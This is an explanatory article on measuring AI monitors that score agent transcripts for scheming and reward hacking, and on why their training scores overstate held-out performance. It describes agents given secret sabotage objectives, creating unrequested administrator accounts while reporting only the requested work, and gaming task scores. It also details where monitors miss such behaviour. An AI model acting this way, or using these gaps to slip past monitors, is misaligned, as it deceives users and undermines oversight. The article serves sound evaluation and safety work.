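# Why trained AI monitors score better in training than on held-out tests

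## Trained monitors and the scores they learn from

An AI monitor is a model that reads a record of what another AI system did and scores how likely it is that the system misbehaved. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to add a storage bucket to a company's cloud infrastructure. The agent adds a working bucket, but it also creates an account with administrator rights that nobody requested, and its closing message mentions only the bucket. The monitor then has to score the transcript. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built part of the test set for *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* from tasks of this kind.

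The monitor's task is difficult because cloud configurations create accounts all the time, often for good reasons. The monitor has to compare what the engineer asked for, what the agent did, and what the agent reported. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, wrote these comparisons into the prompt of a similar monitor.

### What a monitor reads and returns

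A trajectory is the record of an agent's work on one task: the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (such as a shell command or an edit to a file) and the results. Storf and colleagues delete the agent's private reasoning before the monitor sees the trajectory, because a model's written reasoning can misrepresent what drove its choices, heavy training can make it illegible, and later models may not reason in readable text at all. Deleting the reasoning also removes some useful evidence, since some agents revealed a hidden task there but left no evidence of it in their tool calls.

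Most monitors of AI agents are ordinary language models working from a prompt. The prompt can be a one-sentence request for a suspicion score between 1 and 10, as in Storf and colleagues' baseline. It can also be very long. *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that also makes monitoring products, starts from a prompt of about 281 lines. It includes a definition of the failure to look for, a procedure for reasoning through the transcript, a scale with an explanation of each score, and a worked example.

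Monitors also differ in what they output. Storf and colleagues' monitors write out their reasoning and end with a whole number from 1 to 10. If there is no valid number, the score counts as 5. The fast version of Martin and Roger's monitor produces a single token (the unit of text that a language model reads and writes), which is "1" for misbehaviour or "0" for none. The score is the model's probability for "1" divided by the sum of its probabilities for "1" and "0". Their slower version reasons first and then gives a number from 0 to 100. None of these scores can safely be read as a probability. For example, a score of 8 out of 10 does not mean that eight in ten transcripts with that score are bad.

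The monitor flags every trajectory that scores at or above a set threshold, such as 7. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, human reviewers at frontier AI companies examine the flagged activity and judge whether it is concerning. A monitor that runs while the agent is still working can block the action instead, as the product in Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* does.

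### Three ways to optimise a monitor

Optimising a monitor means changing it to raise a score. Different methods use different scores, and the score is rarely exactly the one the monitor's owner cares about.

The method that needs the fewest resources changes only the model's prompt. Storf and colleagues collected 15 candidate prompts, twelve from frontier models and three of their own, tested each with three language models on a set of labelled trajectories, and kept the combination with the best detection score. They also revised prompts by going through the trajectories a monitor had got wrong, looking for what a more successful monitor had noticed, and writing five versions of the prompt that added this point, ranging from a gentle hint to a strict rule. The best version went forward to the next round. Automatic prompt optimisers can do much the same by using a second language model to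 diagnose the failures and propose new wording.

In all of these, the signal is a score on a labelled set. The automatic tools need a separate score for each trajectory, however, so Storf and colleagues had to give them right-or-wrong results at a cut-off of 5 instead of the ranking measure they used to choose prompts everywhere else.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. The model trains on transcripts paired with correct answers, and the training signal is the probability it assigns to the correct answer. In Martin and Roger's set-up, that answer is one token. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. Storf and colleagues similarly fine-tuned a monitor on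 the 1–10 scale, with a target of 1 for every benign trajectory and 10 for every bad one, so the training data contained no intermediate scores.

Reinforcement learning suits monitors that reason before they answer, because nobody has to supply the correct reasoning. The model writes several responses to the same transcript, a rule grades each final verdict, and training makes the better responses more likely. Martin and Roger sampled eight responses per transcript and rewarded each according to whether its score, from 0 to 100, fell on the correct side of 50. If five of the eight score a bad transcript above 50, and a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.625. In the simplest version of the method, each correct response then counts as 0.375 better than average and each wrong one as 0.625 worse. If all eight get the same reward, there is no difference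 to learn from, and Martin and Roger leave that group out. The reward doesn't depend on the margin, so a score of 51 on a bad transcript gets the same reward as a 99.

The number that reinforcement learning raises is the training reward. "Training score" is the wider term and covers prompt optimisation and fine-tuning as well.

### Where the labels come from

All of this requires trajectories whose correct label is known, and natural ones are scarce. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, built a dataset after it began using monitors and found it had no ground truth to check them against. The dataset includes 103 unprompted examples of generalised reward hacking, which means raising the measured score on a task without doing the task as intended. That is enough to be useful for checking a monitor, but few for training one. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for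 monitors, lists the absence of fully verifiable labels as a central challenge. Real transcripts are plentiful but unlabelled. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 of them, and finding the misbehaviour in them required another set of automated judges.

Examples of scheming are even harder to collect. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with the assigned task while otherwise cooperating to avoid detection. Frontier models seldom do this unprompted, so researchers induce it. Storf and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task in a working computer environment. To get bad examples, they then sent a second message with a secret malicious objective. They deleted that message afterwards, so the agent appears to have come up with the sabotage by itself.

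A program then checked whether the sabotage had worked. If the objective was to disable a monitoring function, for example, the program ran the function and checked the result. Only trajectories that passed got the "bad" label. Storf and colleagues discarded the roughly 49% of secret-objective trajectories that failed, because an agent that ignores the instruction and one that tries and fails can leave the environment in the same state. This filtering makes the labels trustworthy, but it also means the bad half of the data contains only successful sabotage.

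Running agents in working environments is expensive, so Storf and colleagues used trajectories from those runs only for testing and trained their monitors entirely on synthetic ones. In their STRIDE pipeline, a language model writes a whole trajectory in one go, including the output of tools that never ran, and a second model critiques its realism until the result passes. In their other pipeline, Gloom, one model plays an agent with a secret goal while another plays the computer. A checker that is given the secret goal then confirms that the trajectory contains the misbehaviour. A checker given only the transcript would discard the cases it failed to recognise, which are likely to be the ones a monitor would also miss.

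Synthetic data can contain too few ambiguous cases. Martin and Roger told the model that generated their training conversations about cyberattacks to keep to clear-cut cases. That helps with labeling, but it presumably also makes the training set easier than the traffic a monitor would handle in use.

A compromise is to add misbehaviour to real sessions. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tests 16 language models on coding sessions into which Apollo had inserted failures such as exposed credentials and unwanted deletions. Because of methods like this, Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) lists near-unlimited data among the attractions of monitoring. Some of the labels are less reliable, though. For its study of prompts, Apollo Research took its reference scores from a combination of models and warned of circularity,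 because the scoring scale that helped to set those scores also appeared in the prompts being tested.

### Misses, false alarms and rankings

Take ten trajectories, five bad and five benign, and two monitors that score them from 1 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Trajectory | Label | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | bad | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | bad | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | bad | 6 | 7 |
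| 5 | bad | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | benign | 8 | 6 |
| 7 | benign | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | benign | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | benign | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | benign | 1 | 2 |

With a threshold of 6, monitor A flags four of the five bad trajectories and one of the five benign ones. Its miss rate (the share of bad trajectories it doesn't flag) and its false alarm rate (the share of benign trajectories it flags) are both 20%. With a threshold of 9, A flags no benign trajectories but misses three of the bad ones.

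AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad trajectory gets a higher score than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The five bad and five benign trajectories in the table form 25 pairs of one bad and one benign trajectory. Under monitor A, trajectories 1 and 2 each outscore all five benign ones, trajectories 3 and 4 outscore four each, and trajectory 5 outscores two. The bad trajectory therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.8. Under monitor B, four bad trajectories outscore all five benign ones and the fifth outscores none, which also gives 20 pairs and an AUROC of 0.8.

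But B is the better monitor. With a threshold of 7, it catches four bad trajectories and raises no false alarms, whereas A can catch only two without also flagging trajectory 6, which is benign. Partial AUROC (pAUROC) reflects this difference. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of bad trajectories caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold is lowered, and pAUROC counts only the left-hand end of that curve. Storf and colleagues stop at a false alarm rate of 0.2 and divide the area by 0.2, so that a perfect monitor gets 1 and a random one gets 0.1. With five benign trajectories, a rate of 0.2 is a single false alarm, so pAUROC here is the share of bad trajectories that score higher than the top benign one, which is 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B.

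This measure also shows why a monitor should give graded scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the monitor, Storf and colleagues got a pAUROC of about 0.27 from yes-or-no answers and 0.905 from the 1–10 scale.

Changing a monitor's prompt can act mostly like changing its threshold. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) labelled 60 short episodes by replaying each one in a simulator and checking every action against two known ways of gaming the score. Under one prompt, a small monitor caught 13 of the 14 attempts to game the score but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. Under another, it flagged none of the honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. The monitor's ranking of the episodes changed much less. Its AUROC for separating the attempts from honest failures in which mistakes had also left the score too high was 0.70 under the first prompt and 0.64 under the second. These figures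 are rough because there were only 14 attempts.

### Ten bad trajectories in 100,000

Storf and colleagues' datasets hold as many bad trajectories as benign ones, a balance nobody expects in real traffic. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 trajectories, 10 of them bad, and a monitor catches 9 of the 10 with a false alarm rate of 1%. It then also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged transcripts contain misbehaviour. If the false alarm rate turns out to be 3% on new data, the monitor raises about 3,000 false alarms while catching the same nine cases. At ten minutes a transcript, review time rises from roughly 170 hours to 500.

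AUROC could easily obscure a change like that, since the part of the curve below a 3% false alarm rate contributes at most 0.03 to the total. Even pAUROC with a limit of 20% is lenient, because a 20% rate would mean 20,000 false alarms here. For their strongest classifiers, Martin and Roger use a stricter measure called log-AUC. It covers false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

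Whichever measure a developer picks, the training score is a proxy for how well the monitor detects misbehaviour that nobody has yet labelled. Some of a gain in the training score may carry over to that detection, and some may only widen the gap between the training score and the score on trajectories kept out of training. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it, is a reason to expect that some of the gain will not carry over.

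## How the gap is defined and measured

The generalisation gap is the training score minus the held-out score, both on the same metric. If a monitor classifies 95% of its training trajectories correctly and 78% of the trajectories from an environment it has never seen, the gap is 17 percentage points. The monitor may have overfit to the specific trajectories it was trained on, or it may have learned patterns that don't carry over to the new environment. Testing it on unseen trajectories from the training environments can distinguish these two problems.

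The extra set contains fresh trajectories of the same kind as the training data. They come from the same environments and the same agents, and researchers induced the misbehaviour in the same way, but the monitor has not seen these particular runs. Let *T* be the score on the training trajectories, *F* the score on the fresh ones and *N* the score on a new kind of data. Then:

*T* − *N* = (*T* − *F*) + (*F* − *N*)

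The difference *T* − *F* comes from fitting and selection. During fitting, the monitor learns chance features of its training trajectories. Selection increases the difference when a developer tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score, because that score is usually partly luck. The difference *F* − *N* comes from distribution shift, such as new environments, longer transcripts or unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Collecting more trajectories from the same environments usually reduces *T* − *F* but may leave *F* − *N* unchanged.

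### The same metric on both sides

Reinforcement learning runs report mean reward, while held-out tests usually report AUROC, so it is easy to subtract one from the other by mistake. The result is meaningless because the two metrics can differ even on the same scores. Suppose the reward is 1 for a score on the correct side of 50 and 0 otherwise, and a monitor gives 49 to every bad trajectory and 10 to every benign one. On a balanced set, its mean reward is 0.5 because it gets every bad trajectory wrong, but its AUROC is 1 because every bad trajectory scores higher than every benign one. Subtracting the AUROC from the mean reward gives −0.5, although both were computed from the same scores.

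Other rewards can instead overstate the gap. In *RH-Detect*, a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) trained one monitor with a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the monitor's stated probability of reward hacking and *y* is 1 for a bad trajectory and 0 for a benign one. A monitor that always answers 50% earns 0.75 under this rule and has an AUROC of 0.5. Subtracting the AUROC from the reward would give a gap of 0.25 for a monitor that has learned nothing.

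The reward curve also averages over many versions of the monitor, since the weights change throughout the run. Researchers can fix this by freezing the final monitor, running it over the training trajectories again under test conditions, and computing the test metric on the results. Prompt optimisation needs the same re-scoring when the optimiser uses right-or-wrong results and the test metric is pAUROC, as with the automatic tools Storf and colleagues used.

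Comparing scores on the same metric can still mislead if the proportion of bad examples differs between the sets. A monitor with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 2% has an accuracy of 0.84 when half the examples are bad and 0.95 when one-tenth are, an 11-point difference with no change in the monitor's behavior. AUROC, miss rates and false alarm rates don't depend on this proportion.

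### The untrained baseline

The table below gives invented accuracies for a monitor before and after training. All the test sets are balanced.

| Monitor | Training data | Fresh data, same kind | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Untrained | – | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The trained monitor's gap is 0.17, of which 0.05 comes from fitting and selection and 0.12 from shift. The untrained monitor also loses 0.10 on the new source, so 0.10 of the 0.12 is due to the new source being harder. Training added 0.10 on familiar data and 0.08 on the new source, so only the remaining 0.02 is a gain that did not carry over.

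Now suppose the untrained monitor had scored 0.80 on the new source as well. The gap would still be 0.17, but training would have made the monitor slightly worse on that source. A gap therefore means little without an untrained baseline. To learn whether training helped, a developer can compare the trained and untrained monitors on the new source, then use the gap to examine the part of the gain that did not carry over.

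This arithmetic assumes that a harder source lowers both monitors' scores by the same number of points, which is only roughly true. Training halved the error rate on familiar data (from 20% to 10%) but cut it by only about a quarter on the new source (from 30% to 22%). The improvement appears to transfer less well when measured by this proportional drop in errors than when measured in points. Reporting all five numbers lets readers judge the transfer both ways.

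The baseline has to match the trained monitor in everything except training. Changing only the answer format more than tripled the pAUROC of one of Storf and colleagues' monitors, so a baseline with a different format could easily create a false gain or hide a real one. Quan and colleagues use a properly matched baseline. They report the untrained model's score on each source beside the trained model's, and they read out the answer the same way for both.

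A developer can also estimate the highest score a monitor could reach on the new source by optimising one on some trajectories from that source and testing it on others. If that monitor scores no better than the original monitor, the shift in data did not limit the original's score. Storf and colleagues ran this check with 1,000 trajectories from their test environments.

### Errors in the labels

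A test measures agreement with labels, and some labels are wrong. Let *N*\* be the monitor's accuracy on the new source against the truth. The decomposition then gains a third term:

*T* − *N*\* = (*T* − *F*) + (*F* − *N*) + (*N* − *N*\*)

Suppose *N*\* is 0.78 and 5% of the labels on the new source are randomly wrong. The monitor agrees with the label when both are right (0.78 × 0.95) or both are wrong (0.22 × 0.05), so its measured accuracy is 0.752. If the training labels are clean, the measured gap is about 0.20, although the monitor's real drop in accuracy is 0.17.

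Training labels can plausibly be cleaner than test labels. A developer who generates synthetic data can choose the label first and write the trajectory to match, whereas somebody has to judge natural data afterwards. Quan and colleagues, who take their labels from several older datasets, caution that a source with noisier labels may look harder for reasons unrelated to detection. *AutoMonitor-Bench* uses yes-or-no labels to limit ambiguity, so it treats mild and severe misbehaviour alike.

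Random errors in the labels usually lower a good monitor's score, but errors that the labels share with the monitor raise it. Shared errors are more dangerous because nothing in the result looks wrong.

### Splitting the data

The usual way to get a held-out set is to shuffle all the trajectories and set a fifth aside. Many monitoring datasets pair a bad and a benign response to the same task, so a random split can put one in training and the other in the test, which then includes a task from the training data. Quan and colleagues prevent this by computing a hash of each prompt (a short code that is the same for identical texts) and keeping all examples with the same hash on the same side of the split. They acknowledge that this doesn't catch paraphrases. Synthetic data needs the same grouping by scenario if the generator writes several trajectories per scenario.

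Grouping by prompt still gives only *F*. To get *N*, a developer has to leave out a whole source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much difference this makes for a simpler detector, which uses a language model's internal activations to classify a single prompt as malicious or not. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, some with attacks and others with ordinary requests or emails. Under ordinary cross-validation, in which a classifier trained on four-fifths of the prompts scores the remaining fifth, AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin instead left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on that dataset, AUROC fell to 0.912.

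Since no AUROC can exceed 1, fitting and selection can account for at most 0.004 here. Harder data can't explain the drop of 0.084 either, because rotating through the sources means both figures cover the same prompts. The figures differ in whether the classifier had trained on other prompts from the same dataset. Some of the drop may still come from pooling, since the second figure combines the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers (two of the datasets were merged), and those scores may not share a scale.

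Across the four language models that Fomin tested, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. It also varied widely between datasets. On the six with an official test set, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points.

The measured gap also depends on how much the left-out source differs from the others. Two of Fomin's datasets contain plain harmful requests and closely resemble each other. Classifiers got 71% of these requests right when one of the two datasets was still in training, but only 45% when both were left out. A source-held-out test can therefore be quite easy when a very similar dataset stays in the training data.

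The kind of misbehaviour can also be new, even in a familiar environment. Kezendirane tested monitors on a way of gaming the score that none of their prompts named. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had caught all ten scripted examples of the two named exploits, but it flagged none of the 25 examples of the unnamed one. It usually described the agent's actions correctly. A much smaller monitor flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened. A developer who looked only at the verdicts would conclude that the small monitor had understood the new exploit.

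### Scores for each source

A pooled score puts trajectories from all sources into one calculation. The simplest problem with this is that larger sources count for more. If a monitor has an accuracy of 0.95 on a source with 900 trajectories and 0.55 on a source with 100, its pooled accuracy is 0.91, which barely reflects the low accuracy on the smaller source.

Pooled AUROC has a worse problem, because it also compares bad trajectories from one source with benign trajectories from another. Take an invented test with two sources:

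| Source | Bad | Benign | Typical score | AUROC within the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 2 | 0.5 |

The monitor has learned only to recognise which source a trajectory came from. It scores every trajectory from A above every trajectory from B, but can't tell bad from benign within either source. Of the 10,000 pairs of one bad and one benign trajectory, 8,100 have the bad one from A and the benign one from B, and the monitor ranks all of these correctly. It ranks about half of the 1,800 pairs within a source correctly, and none of the 100 pairs with the bad trajectory from B and the benign one from A. Its pooled AUROC is therefore 0.90.

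In Fomin's data, six datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so a detector could label their prompts correctly just by recognizing which dataset they came from. A classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time. Easy benign datasets also raise the average held-out accuracy, because the detectors score close to 100% on them whether or not those datasets were in training. On five datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts, accuracy fell by 12.5 points when a dataset was left out of training.

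Pooling can also make a monitor look worse if the monitor gives unusually high scores to everything from a mostly benign source. Among the untrained models that Quan and colleagues tested, Qwen 3.5 Flash has a pooled AUROC of 0.962 and a per-source average of 0.943, while GPT-5 Nano has a pooled AUROC of 0.817 and a per-source average of 0.857. The average can still conceal a low score on one of the six sources, so the score for each source should be reported too.

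### Intervals and thresholds

Bad trajectories are scarce, so many differences between monitors could be due to chance. Developers usually check this with the bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the existing one, at random and with replacement, so some trajectories appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives an interval. Trajectories from the same scenario are not independent, so developers should draw whole scenarios instead of single trajectories, as in Kezendirane's study.

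That study's intervals are wide because it had only 14 attempts to game the score. Gemini's AUROC for separating these attempts from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80 (interval 0.66 to 0.93), and the small monitor's with the same prompt was 0.64 (0.53 to 0.77). The intervals overlap, but because both monitors judged the same episodes, bootstrapping the difference between their AUROCs would be a sharper test. A later study had only four attempts and one comparable honest failure, so the small monitor's AUROC of 0.75 rested on four comparisons, and Kezendirane treats it as uninformative.

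By the same arithmetic, the gain from 0.70 to 0.78 on the new source in the invented example above would have a margin of error of about 0.09 either way if each monitor were tested on a separate set of 200 trajectories, so there may be no real improvement. Running both monitors on the same trajectories usually narrows the margin. The margin accounts only for the chance of drawing different trajectories from the tested sources, so even a narrow margin doesn't show how well the monitor will do on other sources.

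AUROC and pAUROC don't account for the choice of a threshold, which somebody has to make before the monitor is used. A monitor can rank trajectories equally well on two sources but give everything on the second a higher score. A threshold chosen on the first source then produces many false alarms on the second, even though the AUROC is the same. To test for this, the developer picks a threshold on one source, for instance the one that gives a false alarm rate of 1%, and applies it unchanged to another. Both the miss rate and the false alarm rate on the second source should be reported.

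In Fomin's results, at a threshold of 0.5, the detectors flagged 0.4% of the prompts in a left-out dataset of general questions and instructions, but 17.4% of the messages in a left-out dataset of ordinary company emails. The threshold that best balanced catching bad prompts against raising false alarms ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, so no single threshold would have suited them all.

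Training can also improve a monitor's ranking while making its scores less accurate as probabilities. After fine-tuning, Quan and colleagues' monitor had a higher average AUROC on left-out sources, but two standard measures of error in its stated probabilities got worse.

### How a held-out set stops being held out

A developer who looks at the test score, changes the monitor and looks again is slowly training on the test set. Choosing a threshold or deciding when to stop training in this way has the same effect as rewriting a prompt. Statisticians have methods for reusing a held-out set while limiting overfitting to it, but it is simpler to make every choice before looking at the test score and to look only once.

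Kezendirane's study gives a small example of how repeated looks at the data can mislead. Several of its prompts were written after a look at pilot results, in which two ideas seemed to help: having the monitor fill in a checklist, and giving it structured evidence about each change the agent made. Kezendirane then wrote down the analysis plan before collecting the main data, and neither benefit appeared in that data. Without the new data, the paper might have reported both ideas as improvements. Public datasets carry a further risk that splitting the data can't remove, because the monitor's underlying model may already have been trained on them.

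Labels from a model that resembles the monitor cause a different problem, because the two models can make the same mistakes. Suppose a set contains 100 bad trajectories, and the labelling model mistakes 15 subtle ones for benign. The monitor misses the same 15 and five others, so its true miss rate is 20%. But only 85 trajectories are labelled bad, and the monitor misses five of them, so its measured miss rate is about 6%. The 15 shared mistakes count as correct verdicts on benign trajectories, and a better monitor that caught them would be penalised for false alarms. Labels from programs that check what the agent actually did avoid this problem, but they restrict the test to misbehaviour that a program can verify.

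Filters can remove hard cases unintentionally. In an early version of one of Storf and colleagues' synthetic pipelines, the model that checked transcripts for realism flagged the misbehaviour, and the revisions then deleted it. They fixed this by telling the checker to ignore the misaligned actions. Missing results can have the same effect. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both have a pooled AUROC of 0.960 in Quan and colleagues' benchmark, but Grok's score excludes METR's dataset of agent runs because the provider withdrew the model before it could be tested there. That dataset is one of the two sources on which the strongest models did worst.

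A test is also too easy if its benign runs look nothing like misbehaviour. For example, a monitor might flag 1% of successful benign runs and 20% of those in which the agent honestly failed. Its false alarm rate would be about 2% on a test where 5% of benign runs are failures, but 8.6% in real use if 40% are failures. Storf and colleagues' Gloom pipeline can produce difficult benign cases by telling an honest agent to be clumsy or make accidental errors.

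Kezendirane calls honest failures a monitor's hardest benign cases, but the study's own results support this only in part. In its largest set, a small monitor flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. This modest difference suggests that the monitor tended to flag ordinary work in general. However, nearly all of those failures had a visible score below the agent's real progress, so they did not look much like gaming. A later set of 25 scripted failures is a better test because all of them had inflated scores. With one combination of prompt and evidence, Gemini flagged seven of these, compared with three of 35 honest failures in the earlier set. With so few cases, this difference is suggestive at best.

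Some benign cases test whether a monitor can tell harmful content from harmful conduct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes "refusal twins", which are identical to a harmful run up to the point where the model refuses. If the model refuses the harmful request immediately, it takes no harmful action, so a flag counts as a false alarm. A monitor that reacts mainly to alarming words will do badly on these cases.

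The benchmark also checks when a monitor flags a run. At a fixed operating point, most monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of one group of harmful runs, but they scored only 0.14 to 0.50 on a measure that gives credit for flags during the harmful part of the run. The low scores were almost entirely due to flagging too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Early warnings can be useful, and allowing a four-message grace period raised the scores by 0.14 to 0.27. A test with one label for the whole transcript would have counted all of these flags as equally good.

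### Long transcripts

Trajectories in real use can differ in length from those in training. The synthetic trajectories that Storf and colleagues used for optimisation have a median length of about 4,500 tokens in one pipeline and 21,800 in the other, whereas their test environments produce both very short and very long ones. Tests often exclude the longest trajectories. When Storf and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompt optimisation, a limit of 24,000 tokens reduced their test set from 7,500 trajectories to about 6,700. Quan and colleagues left out everything above 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of 5,174 cases. Scores from such tests are weak evidence of how well a monitor would handle an agent that works for a whole day.

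Accuracy varied a good deal even below the limit. Four of the strongest untrained models in Quan and colleagues' benchmark were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on its two sources of long tool-use trajectories than on the other four sources, and their AUROC was about 8 to 12 points lower. But GPT-5 Nano was 9.4 points more accurate on the long ones. Quan and colleagues point out that length is only one possible cause, since the sources also differ in their tasks, the kinds of misbehaviour they contain and how people checked the labels. An untrained baseline reveals this sort of drop, which can't be overfitting because nobody had trained these models as monitors.

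To isolate the effect of length, a researcher has to make transcripts longer while keeping everything else the same. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes such an experiment, using generated agent trajectories of 2 to 64 turns. The relevant information appears at the midpoint, and the surrounding turns are unrelated to the correct answer. When monitors received a single transcript, designed not to reveal the answer, their accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Adding a second transcript and a rule made the task solvable, and average accuracy then declined smoothly as the transcripts grew.

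No individual monitor matched that average. Two of the seven were near-perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop. An average easily hides this, since five monitors at 0.98 and two at 0.55 have a mean of 0.86, which is not close to any monitor's score. The transcripts are artificial, so the drop may be a different size in real agent work, but the result is a good reason to measure each monitor separately.

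To measure the effect of transcript length, researchers can score both the trained and untrained versions of a monitor on short, medium and long transcripts from the same source. If both versions score worse as transcripts get longer, the underlying model has trouble with long transcripts. If only the trained version does, it has probably learned something that works only on transcripts as short as those it trained on.

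## Theory of why optimising a score makes it misleading

Suppose a developer tests 15 prompts for a monitor on the same 225 labelled trajectories and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. Suppose also that all 15 have a true accuracy of 0.90. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 0.02, so some prompts score above 0.90 by luck and others below it. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 15 scores is on average 1.74 standard errors, or about 0.035, above the true accuracy. The developer therefore keeps a prompt that scores about 0.935 on these trajectories but will average 0.90 on new ones.

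In practice the errors are correlated, because all the prompts are scored on the same trajectories and an unusually easy set raises every score. With a correlation of 0.75, three-quarters of each error's variance comes from a part that all the prompts share, and the rest from a part specific to each prompt. The shared part doesn't affect which prompt scores highest, and it averages to zero over many possible test sets. Only the specific part inflates the highest score. Its standard deviation is 0.01, half of the full error's 0.02, so the inflation falls to about 0.017.

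The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 100 equally good prompts looks 2.5 standard errors too good on average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Quadrupling the number of trajectories halves both the standard error and the inflation. A gap of ten points is therefore hard to explain by picking the best of a few dozen prompts, unless the test set is very small.

### A margin for many candidates

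These are averages, and a developer may want a limit that holds with high probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, provides one. For a single monitor tested on *n* trajectories, the probability that its measured accuracy is off by *ε* or more is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²). For *k* monitors, the probability that at least one of them is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives:

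*ε* = √( ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*n*) )

With 15 prompts, 1,000 trajectories and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is about 0.057. This means there is at least a 95% chance that all 15 measured accuracies, including that of the highest-scoring prompt, are within 5.7 percentage points of the true ones. The margin would be 0.043 for a single prompt and 0.082 for 15,000 prompts.

The step from one monitor to *k* doesn't require the monitors' errors to be independent, so the monitors can share a test set. But the trajectories must be independent, and the developer must fix the list of candidates before seeing any results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same two steps to bound the errors in scores that come from overlapping comparisons.

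Prompt optimisers break the second condition because they use the monitor's mistakes to write new prompts. *k* must then be the number of prompts that the procedure could have produced. For prompts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, ln *k* is about 11,500, and the margin with 1,000 trajectories is 2.4. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so this margin is useless. Getting back to a margin of 0.057 would take about 1.8 million trajectories. Real prompt searches probably overfit far less than this, since they try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and fairly sensible ones, but we can't confirm this with the formula.

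### Why the margin doesn't cover new kinds of data

Hoeffding's inequality compares the average over a sample with the average over the population it came from. If the trajectories came from three cloud environments, the margin applies to those three and not to a fourth. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that the inequality does not hold across domains, so the standard bound on error doesn't either. The inequality therefore limits the part of the gap due to fitting and selection, but not the part due to distribution shift.

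Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that does cover the shift. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

*e*_new(*h*) ≤ *e*_old(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*

Here *h* is the monitor, *e*_old is its error rate on the kind of data it trained on, and *e*_new is its error rate on the new kind. The quantity *d* measures how much the two kinds of data differ for monitors of this type. Two monitors may disagree with each other more often on one kind of data than on the other, and ½*d* is the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all possible pairs. The last term, *λ*, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single monitor of this type can achieve.

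For example, a monitor might have an error rate of 0.10 on the old data. If the largest difference in disagreement is 0.20, and the best single monitor has error rates of 0.02 and 0.04 on the two datasets, the bound on the first monitor's error rate on the new data is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.36.

A developer can estimate *d* without labels by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart. The more accurate the classifier, the larger *d* is. Fomin's classifier told datasets apart with 96.6% accuracy. If a classifier did as well on equal samples from two sources, ½*d* would be about 0.93 or more, and the bound would allow almost any error rate. But the bound is only an upper limit. The sources may differ in formatting or subject matter that the monitor ignores, in which case it could do equally well on both.

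The term *λ* is harder to deal with because estimating it requires labels from the new source. It is large when the two sources need contradictory rules. For example, if one company lets its agents create administrator accounts, another forbids it, and the transcripts don't include either policy, no single monitor can be right about both companies. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when *λ* is large, minimising the error on the old data can't be expected to produce a good classifier for the new data.

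### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The bounds limit how large the gap can be but don't describe how optimisation produces it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy destroys its relationship with the target. In their basic model, somebody who can't observe the target keeps only the options whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. In the case of monitoring, the options are the monitors the developer could end up with, the proxy is the training score, and the target is how well the monitor detects real misbehaviour in use.

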